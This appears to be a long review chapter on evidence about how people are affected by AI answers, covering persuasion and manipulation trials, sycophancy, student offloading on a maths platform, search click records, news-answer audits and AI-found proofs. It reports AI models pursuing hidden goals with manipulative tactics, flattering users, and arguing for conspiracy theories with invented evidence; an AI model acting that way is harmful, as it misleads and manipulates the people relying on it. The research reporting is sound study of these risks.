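Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, studied manipulation more directly. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into the riskier of two funds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, and told another not to deceive people, without mentioning those tactics. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

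In the conversations about public policy, the AI used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. But the AI often changed people's minds about equally with and without those instructions. People were less likely to move towards its position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

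The AI's advantage over the cards was greatest for investments and smallest for supplements. With investments, people were also more willing to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. The researchers counted every change of mind, whatever its cause, so honest arguments may explain many of the changes. The studies show that a model with a hidden goal can influence decisions, but not how much of that influence comes from manipulation.

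### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after the first of their 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders.

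An effect that fades can still matter if people act on it first. For example, a voter's change of mind only has to last until election day to help a campaign. In the 2026 experiments, people also received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who talked about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later, but the charity would have kept the first donation.

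Changing what people believe doesn't always change what they do. In the experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues with newer models, arguments against conspiracy theories reduced the share of people willing to post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for the theories raised it by 8.8 points at most, even where they raised belief substantially. The posts were mock posts, so the experiment measured what people said they would share. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), conversations about the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American activist, increased trust in the official explanation but didn't change support for political violence, which was already very low.

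People also give experiments more attention than they give most political messages. Conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes, and perhaps few people would choose to argue about policy with a chatbot for that long. But people may ask a chatbot for personal advice for months, which an experiment with a single conversation can't reproduce. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI about personal dilemmas changed how people approached their close relationships.

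### Defences that researchers have tested

Labeling messages as AI-generated has done little so far to help people resist them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by about 9.7 points on average, and the AI label didn't reduce this effect. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* notes that the messages were deliberately factual, so labels might have more effect on weaker arguments.

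Labels on AI-made content may even backfire. The Debrief describes a study in which the labels made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible. The European Union's AI Act requires such labels, as Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* explains. Labels may be useful for other reasons, but readers can't tell whether something is true just by knowing that an AI wrote it.

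There is also little evidence that warnings help people resist AI persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, the AI's effect was 9.1 points among people told that it would try to change their minds, compared with 10.9 among those who weren't. That difference could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. The AI also mostly argued against claims that evidence contradicts, so people had good reason to be persuaded despite the warning. A warning might help more against bad arguments.

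Inoculation goes further by showing people a weakened example of a misleading tactic before they encounter the tactic itself. Research on ordinary misinformation suggests this can help people recognise such tactics, but the AI experiments above didn't include it. Learning to spot appeals to guilt would also do little to protect people from a long list of plausible claims.

There is stronger evidence that hearing a rebuttal helps. After GPT-4o without its safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, people learned in a second conversation that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims corrected. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This gives some support for asking a chatbot for the strongest case against what it has just said. But someone who does this doesn't know which case is misleading, and a model that can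 argue well for either side could talk them out of a true belief. It is safer to find the facts on which the two cases disagree and check them elsewhere.

### Defences that are plausible

None of the trials above tested **checking an argument's key facts**, but their results suggest it is worth doing. Nobody can check 37 claims during a conversation, so it makes sense to start with the ones the conclusion depends on. If an AI argues that a council should close a bus route because few people use it, the passenger numbers matter more than the age of the buses. People can check these claims with the same steps they would use for any factual answer.

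This defence fails when someone misleads people with true statements, which researchers call paltering. For example, governments have carried out secret experiments on their citizens, but this doesn't show that the white trails behind aircraft are one of them. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.5 points. So people also need to ask what an argument leaves out.

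**Hiding one's own view** should give a sycophantic model less to agree with. Someone who has quarrelled with a flatmate about cleaning could describe both sides and ask what would be fair, without saying which flatmate they are. Experiments support the idea, since Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested. But a one-sided account can still reveal the user's opinion. Asking how the other flatmate would describe the quarrel may help, because agreeable models tend to leave out the other person's side.

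**Delaying a decision** may help because the effects of persuasion fade and a delay leaves time to check. However, the follow-ups took place after weeks or months, so they don't show the effect of waiting overnight. A delay could also weaken the effect of good arguments. Delay seems most useful when a decision is hard to reverse and the only reason to hurry comes from the conversation.

**Consulting a person** brings in someone who may know the facts of the case and can ask about what the user left out. Friends can flatter too, so the best person to ask is probably someone willing to disagree. For a medical or financial decision, it should be someone with the relevant training.

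Asking for shorter answers is a less certain defence. The AI was no longer more persuasive than human debaters when it had to write briefly and slowly, but its short replies reduced belief in conspiracy theories at least as much as its long ones.

### What developers would have to fix

Users can't change what training rewards. If developers train models on users' immediate approval, users who try to avoid flattery are working against the model's usual behaviour. Myra Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that AI advice by default doesn't tell people they are wrong. Developers could instead reward answers that represent the other side fairly or that people still consider good advice weeks later, though these would be harder to measure.

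Developers can also limit what models will argue for. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its case against them remained about as effective. The researchers also told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

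Tests before release need to cover the subjects and countries where people will use a model, since Akbulut and colleagues found that results from one subject or country didn't reliably carry over to another. The tests also need to measure changes in people's beliefs and decisions, because counting manipulative tactics didn't predict those changes well.

These safeguards wouldn't stop someone from modifying a model that anyone can download. In the 2025 experiments, choosing the replies predicted to be most persuasive raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model.

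## Records of how people use AI answers in practice

Records of ordinary use can track people for years as they do graded coursework or ask their own questions. But people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and the records show only what people did. A log can show that a student spent two minutes on a problem, but not whether the student understood it quickly or copied the answer.

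### A mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT

The American publisher McGraw Hill runs ALEKS, an online mathematics program that more than four million students use each year. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records of students practising on it between 2015 and 2025.

They compared two kinds of problem. Word problems, such as working out when two trains will meet, consist entirely of text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems require the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over. A change that affected all students' work, such as a weaker intake or a faster website, should have shown up in both kinds. The researchers modelled the average logarithm of the time students spent on topic j in quarter q as

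δⱼ + τ_q + β × Sⱼ × T_q

where δⱼ is the topic's usual level and τ_q is whatever changed for all topics in that quarter. Sⱼ is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and T_q counts the quarters since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. So β measures how much faster or slower word problems became each quarter, compared with graph problems. For college students it was −0.0284. Over eleven quarters that multiplies the time by e^(11 × −0.0284), or about 0.73. A word problem that would otherwise have taken ten minutes took about seven minutes and 20 seconds.

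The researchers also used a version of ALEKS that colleges rely on to place new students in mathematics courses. Students usually take this placement test at home, practise, and then take it again. Some tests are supervised at a campus centre. To measure what students had retained, the researchers used the questions, about one in 30, that the program picks at random rather than to suit the student.

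| Setting | Measure | Change in word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, Grade 5 (age 10–11) | Time | −1.3% | −8.8 to +6.7 |
| Practice, middle school | Time | −9.0% | −14.9 to −2.9 |
| Practice, high school | Time | −31.3% | −37.3 to −25.4 |
| Practice, college | Time | −26.9% | −34.2 to −19.0 |
| Placement test, unsupervised | Time | −11.6% | −16.3 to −6.5 |
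| Placement test, supervised | Time | 0.0% | −3.0 to +3.1 |
| Placement test, unsupervised | Odds of a right answer | +85% | – |
| Placement test, supervised | Odds of a right answer | −25% | −44 to −2 |

A percentage change in odds differs from the percentage change in marks. Suppose students used to get 60 per cent of word problems right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Under supervision, a 25 per cent fall would take the odds to 1.125 to 1, or 53 per cent right. At home, an 85 per cent rise would take them to about 2.8 to 1, or 74 per cent right, so students would appear to have improved a lot there.

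### How well the comparison isolates AI

Nobody recorded whether any of these students used AI. Rismanchian and colleagues infer that some did because the change began after ChatGPT's release, affected the problems that are easiest to paste into a chatbot, and was largest among students old enough to work unsupervised. ALEKS added no AI tutoring or new hints in this period, so a change in the program probably doesn't explain the pattern.

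The weakest part of the argument is the inference from the placement tests to the practice records. According to the paper's abstract, the fall in time vanishes under supervision, but nobody supervised the practice sessions. The comparison between supervised and unsupervised work comes from the placement tests, which involved different students in different conditions. It is good evidence that students use AI in unsupervised tests, which makes it plausible that they also use it for practice, where they have less reason not to. But it doesn't show that AI caused the whole fall in practice time.

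Before ChatGPT, college students had been getting slower at word problems, relative to graph problems, by about 0.7 per cent a quarter. Allowing for this opposite trend makes the later fall larger, at 35.8 per cent. But that calculation assumes the trend would have continued in a straight line, and the researchers say it looked partly cyclical. They therefore treat the practice times as supporting evidence and base their main causal claims on the supervised tests.

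The 26.9 per cent figure is the estimated gap at the end of the period, not the average over it. In a version of the model with a single drop after ChatGPT's release instead of a steady decline, the estimated fall is 10 per cent for college students and 14 per cent for high school students. The steady decline fits the data better and makes sense if students took up AI gradually.

The result on knowledge matters most, but it rests on much less data. There were 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five per question per quarter. By the main calculation, chance alone would produce an effect this large about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers also shuffled the labels "word" and "graph" among the questions at random. About 6 per cent of these shuffles gave an effect at least as large, compared with 3 per cent when they shuffled only among questions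 of similar difficulty.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no explanation except AI predicts both a fall in supervised scores and a rise in unsupervised ones. But two causes together could produce the same pattern. If students who missed school during the pandemic were worse at reading long problems, their supervised scores on word problems would fall, while AI could still raise their scores at home. Leaving out the quarters from early 2020 to mid-2021 barely changed the estimate, but the later data still include students who were at school during those quarters. The rise in unsupervised scores is therefore strong evidence of AI use during tests, but only weak evidence about why supervised scores fell.

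A language model sorted the problems into the two kinds and agreed with one of the researchers on 86 per cent of a sample of 100. Sorting errors are less of a worry because random mistakes would usually make the effect look smaller. Newer AI systems that can read screenshots and operate a browser would also make it look smaller, because students can use them on graph problems too. Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the paper recommends setting more problems that are hard to hand to AI, a kind ALEKS already includes.

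Supervised scores did not hold up, which suggests that faster learning from good chatbot explanations isn't the main reason students spend less time, though some may learn faster this way. The records are strong evidence that many older students now give unsupervised word problems to chatbots, and suggestive evidence that they know less as a result.

### What people ask chatbots for

ALEKS can measure knowledge because it has built-in tests, but most people who learn with AI use general-purpose chatbots, which have no such tests. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had models classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations, without any person reading them. They classed 49 per cent as "asking" (seeking information or advice) and 40 per cent as "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something). In the other 11 per cent, people were expressing themselves.

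Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, which works out to more than 260 million tutoring or teaching requests a day. Messages seeking information, the closest substitute for a web search, grew from 14 to 24 per cent of the total within a year. One of the researchers notes on the blog forklightning that tutoring requests fluctuate with the school year, which suggests that many concern coursework. The sample leaves out anyone who gave their age as under 18, so it misses many school pupils.

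OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking questions is still the largest category of ChatGPT use outside work, and that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as elsewhere. These figures leave out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that they probably understate business and technical use.

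People who ask an AI to explain something aren't always trying to learn. Someone who types "explain how to solve question 4" may work through the explanation or just copy its last line, and you can't tell which from the message.

Fan describes Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, which gives some idea of how much thinking students hand over. In about 47 per cent, the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Students handed over creative work (39.8 per cent) and analysis (30.2 per cent) far more often than simpler tasks such as recalling facts. Teachers also handed over judgement, having Claude do the grading in nearly half of educators' conversations about assessment.

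A conversation shows only part of what someone did, so these numbers may be less worrying than they sound. The student may have written a draft before opening the chatbot, and the teacher may have read every essay and changed half the marks. Fan calls such labels noisy signs of who did the thinking, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that they can't establish what students learned.

Records are more informative when a platform also measures skill. Fan cites Yao's study of competitive programmers, whose ratings rise and fall with their results. Signs of reliance on AI in practice predicted smaller gains in skill for programmers who used it as a substitute for their own work, but not for those who used it alongside that work. The programmers chose how to use AI, so differences between them could still explain this result. The result does match the difference between automation and augmentation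 in the Middlebury trial.

### Whether people open the sources

A link to a source helps a reader catch an error only if the reader opens the source. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18 per cent of these produced an AI summary above the usual results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary on 1 per cent of their visits to such pages. They clicked on an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session on 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

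Google shows AI summaries more often for some searches than for others, and for 60 per cent of those that begin with a word such as "who" or "why". People may click less after a question like "Who wrote Emma?" because a line of text answers it, with or without AI. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for the length and form of each search and for differences between people. The gaps in clicking and in ending the session remained, but the paper does not claim that the summaries caused them, because searches can differ in other ways.

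In early 2026, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen tested whether Google's AI summaries cause people to click less. They recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension, which removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group. They report in ProMarket that the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain* describes an earlier draft, which found that the share of searches without any click rose from 54 to 72 per cent when a summary appeared. People were about equally satisfied with their searches with or without the summaries. The participants were active desktop users, so phone users may behave differently.

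The setting also matters a great deal. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website in autumn 2024. Some got the usual list of articles, while others also got an AI answer above it, with links to up to five articles.

The AI answers raised the share of searches that led to a click on a cited article by 14 percentage points, far more than Pew's 1 per cent. These readers had come to a newspaper's website, presumably to read articles, and the links led to the same newspaper. But clicks on the ordinary results fell by 21 points, and people read 18 per cent less per search. They searched 29 per cent more often, so each person's total article reading rose by 6 per cent.

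Lee and colleagues also report that total information consumption rose by 82 per cent. They count an AI answer as consumed once it appears on the screen, so the figure may include answers that readers skipped or immediately forgot.

People's own accounts suggest more checking of sources than Pew's browsing records do. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* describes a survey by the research firm GWI in which 50 per cent of people who use AI search features every day said they click through to a cited source, compared with 14 per cent of the least frequent users. Self-reports can exaggerate good habits, but they don't necessarily conflict with the browsing records. Someone who sees 100 summaries and opens one source can truthfully say that they click on sources, even though their recorded rate is 1 per cent.

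Leaving a source unopened is often sensible, because many searches are trivial. Even when result pages had no summary, people in Pew's sample left 85 per cent of them without clicking on a result. None of these records show whether people open sources more often when a mistake would be serious, as they would if they were following good advice about checking.

### Errors in answers about the news

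The more often AI answers misrepresent their sources, the more it matters that people leave those sources unopened. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how often this happens with news. DW, one of the 22 broadcasters that took part, reports that the test covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

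The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the AI assistants' answers they assessed. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, some of which attributed a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. A fifth of the answers had major problems with accuracy, such as invented or outdated information. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25 per cent.

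The 45 per cent figure includes answers with correct facts but a misleading link, so the 20 per cent figure is a better guide to how often a reader would have come away with something wrong. The judges worked for organisations that lose visitors when people read AI answers instead of news sites. Their judgements may still be right, but a repeat with independent judges would be more convincing.

Assistants seem to have been improving. ASIS International reports that an earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers, compared with 37 per cent in the later study. The 37 per cent figure presumably covers only the BBC's part of the later study, since the overall rate was 45 per cent. These results predate the models of 2026. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

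The audit and Pew's figures, even taken together, do not show that readers miss nearly all of these errors. Pew studied summaries in Google's search results, while the broadcasters tested separate assistants with questions about the news. Readers who already know the story can also notice a mistake without clicking on anything.

### Comparing the records with the experiments

Both kinds of evidence indicate that people tend to do less of the work when AI can do it for them. In the Turkish trial, students with ordinary GPT-4 did better in practice and worse in the exam. The placement tests show a similar split between unsupervised and supervised work, but the evidence about its cause is much weaker. Melumad and Yun found that people learned less deeply from AI summaries than from web links, and the search records show that summaries replace many visits to those links. This makes it less likely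 that the experimental results come only from bored participants rushing through a task.

These records don't show how often people accept wrong answers in everyday life. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of an assistant's wrong answers, but that assistant was wrong unusually often. To measure the everyday rate, researchers would need to know both which answers were wrong and what people did with them. The broadcasters' audit covers only the errors, and the browsing records cover only what people did. The effect of sycophancy is hard to measure for a similar reason. A log can show that a chatbot took the user's side in a quarrel, but not whether the user would otherwise have apologised.

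Usage records also cannot show whether people learn from the hundreds of millions of requests for teaching they make each day. Fan proposes linking people's chatbot records, with their consent, to tests they later take without AI. Researchers would also randomly vary whether the chatbot gives answers, hints or feedback, to separate its effects from its users' habits. Specialised tutoring programs already support this kind of research, and one has hosted an estimated 147 studies. Fan found no large-scale study of this kind on general-purpose chatbots.

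## Cases of experts learning from results that machines found

Experts sometimes face a machine's answer that is right, although nobody can yet explain why. This came up early in board games, where a program can show its strength by winning, and it has become common in mathematics since autumn 2026. Most experiments on errors instead give people wrong answers that look right.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

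AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that people lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers recorded the network's activations along the line it preferred and along a worse line from the same position. They then looked for a direction v such that

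v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

for each pair, where z⁺ comes from the better line and z⁻ from the worse one. They favoured directions that used few of the network's numbers. A direction like this picks out something that the better plans have in common, and nobody has to name it in advance.

Many such directions are accidental or match ideas that players already have, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions in which the concept was strongly active. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose the stronger one's moves in other positions of the same kind. Nearly all the candidates failed this test. To check for novelty, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from games between people. A concept passed if the patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better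 than the patterns in human games did.

Four top grandmasters then chose moves for a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices for the same positions, and tried a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or definition for any concept.

| Grandmaster | AlphaZero's move found before | AlphaZero's move found after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
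| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each set had only 12 or 16 positions, so the fourth's gain was one extra correct move. There was also no comparison group. The grandmasters may have learned only that these puzzles tend to have strange answers, and therefore looked beyond their first choice of move. Showing other grandmasters surprising moves unrelated to the concepts would test this.

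The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, and a player could pick AlphaZero's move without understanding its purpose. But grandmasters are unusually able to find that purpose, because they can work out what would happen if they played a different move.

### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides far more data. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had hardly changed for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victories. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these new moves were better than those of earlier years.

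The timing makes it hard to doubt that AI caused the improvement, but it is less clear what the players learned. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals improved most in the early part of the game, where positions recur and players can memorise a program's replies. A player may have memorised even a move that does not appear in earlier game records.

In another analysis by Shin and colleagues, professionals improved once they could use programs that showed the continuations a machine had considered and how it rated them. This suggests that seeing the machine's moves alone wasn't enough. A player with such a program can try a different move and see how the rating changes, and so can ask Woodward's question, "What if things had been different?", as often as they like.

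### What a proof checker guarantees

In chess and Go, winning is evidence that a move was good. Mathematicians rely on proofs, and some proofs are now too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how Lean, the language the Riemann proof is written in, checks such proofs by computer. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms of logic and mathematics. Kernels exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The day after Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof.

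Lean guarantees that the statement someone typed in follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that it is the statement they meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone defined "prime" so that every odd number counted, including 1. Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof would be valid, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch considers this kind of mistake a bigger issue than bugs in Lean.

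The Lean version of a proof can also differ from the version in ordinary language. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, complains that people use such differences to declare AI proofs fallacious. He has a point, since a slip in the prose doesn't undermine a theorem if the Lean statement is the right one. But such slips matter to anyone trying to learn from the prose, which Lean hasn't checked.

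### A theorem about the forces of nature

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe forces between subatomic particles. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had proved that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions until an OpenAI model did so in September 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement, which *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes, the model produced a proof in ordinary language on 9 September, and the Lean version was ready on 16 October.

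OpenAI asked five physicists, including David Gross, Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe, to assess the result, and they accepted it in November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language. They could still vouch for the theorem because Lean had checked the logic and they only had to judge what the statement meant.

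That judgement is controversial. To construct the theory, mathematicians can start with a grid of points in a finite box, then make the grid finer and the box larger. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations converges, but other sequences might converge to a different limit. Similarly, the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on contains one sequence that stays at 0 and another that stays at 1. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* notes that the proof doesn't establish a unique limit for the infinitely large box.

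The mathematician Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result therefore doesn't answer the existence half of the Millennium Prize problem. The official description of the problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, doesn't accept a proof of existence by compactness unless other techniques establish properties of the limit. The committee judged that the proof settles existence, and Jaffe's place on it is good evidence about what the description was meant to require. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". Lean can't resolve this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the problem requires, not about whether the theorem is true.

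### A theorem about the limits of calculation

The determinant of a two-by-two grid of numbers, with a and b above c and d, is ad − bc. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the permanent, ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each is a sum of more than six billion products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. A well-known shortcut computes the determinant of a grid that size with fewer than 1,000 multiplications and divisions. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, which specialists write as VP ≠ VNP.

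Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof by AI on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's documentation said that no human mathematician had checked its proof, so Lean had established the theorem before any mathematician outside the company had read the argument. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that for large n, Anthropic's proof puts the number of steps for an n-by-n grid at no less than

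2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. An efficient method would need at most about n^k steps for some fixed k. Here the exponent keeps growing, so no fixed k is enough. It grows very slowly, however. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the exponent reaches 3 only when n is about 134 million. The best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, so the true cost could still be anywhere in a huge range.

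Within a day, experts could name the main ingredients of the proof. It splits the problem into two cases and uses diagonalisation for one of them, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson prefaced his sketch of the proof with "from what little I understand so far". Fortnow couldn't say what the result means for geometric complexity theory, a research programme that had tried to prove the same theorem with methods this proof hardly uses.

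Although Fortnow and Aaronson both accept the theorem, they also disagree about what else its proof might lead to. P versus NP, the most famous question in their field, is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow thinks the new proof provides no technique for settling this question and that the question "remains far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

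### Checking what people had already proved

AI can also add certainty to proofs that people found. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite systems of symmetry, much as primes are for whole numbers. The human proof that classifies them is about 15,000 pages long, and very few people have ever known all of it. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a complete Lean version. Dozens of AI agents had written it in 24 days, directed by the company's staff.

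The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Specialists can learn something modest but definite from a machine this way, because they can look at a particular page and see what was wrong with it. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company has since converted the Stacks Project, a reference work of some 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

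People can build on AI-written Lean code without reading all of it. Claude needed about 29,500 smaller theorems for its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. In TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that AI-written Lean is now robust enough to build further work on. This makes new results easier to certify, though people may still find them just as hard to understand.

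### What mathematicians want besides certainty

William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* explains why many mathematicians aren't satisfied with a certificate. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes his remark that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". Thurston thought they succeed when they help people to understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. In his view, the 1976 computer proof that four colours are enough for any map was controversial because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

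Thurston also described how he thought he had damaged a field himself. Early in his career, he proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, faster than others could absorb them. Other mathematicians then left the subject, partly because they thought he would soon leave little in it to prove. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others his ways of thinking.

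The mathematician Terence Tao had a similar worry about the Riemann proof, which he compared to strip-mining a landscape. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said soon after the announcement. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof has since shrunk from 17 million lines to 300,000, and to 76,000 in the most compressed version. It also says that some winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are starting to understand the proof.

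A shorter proof helps people only if they can rebuild what was left out. Programmers, for example, can shorten code with tricks that make it harder to follow. So a proof 200 times shorter may not be the great progress it sounds like on Wilkenfeld's theory that understanding is compression.

As a student in 1985, Fortnow learned the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes how he spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had verified every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. He had none, which put him in much the same position as Strevens's physics students. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

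The people who have learned most from AI proofs seem to be those who rework them. Aaronson describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but they carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Simplifying a proof requires knowing which parts are unnecessary, so their work is better evidence that they understood it than a successful Lean check would be.

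AI can also help experts understand these results. OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers on 6 October, and many experts found them hard to read. Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite one, got a clearer version, and recommends asking AI for help when stuck on a step. The Yang–Mills committee published the Lean code but at first kept the long prose proof private. Within hours, according to Woit, other groups had used AI agents to write explanations from the code. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that the committee later released the prose proof as well.

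People may learn less from a proof that is easier to read. Fortnow recalls the computer scientist Noam Nisan telling him that a badly written proof leads to better understanding, because readers have to work out the details for themselves. This resembles the finding that hints teach better than complete answers, though nobody seems to have tested the idea with experts and proofs.

### Whether an opaque source limits understanding

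Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can gain understanding from a machine-learning model even if they don't know how it works. In her view, this understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. A network that identifies skin cancer from photographs can contribute to understanding because doctors already know a good deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. But however accurate it is, a network meant to infer sexual orientation from faces can't contribute in the same way, because nobody has established what its success depends on, which might be grooming or camera angles.

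Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagree, arguing that not knowing how a model works limits what people can understand with it. They accept that an opaque model can provide understanding in a weak sense, for instance by showing that two things are related. But they say that explaining why something happens requires knowing which factors the model relies on and how it combines them.

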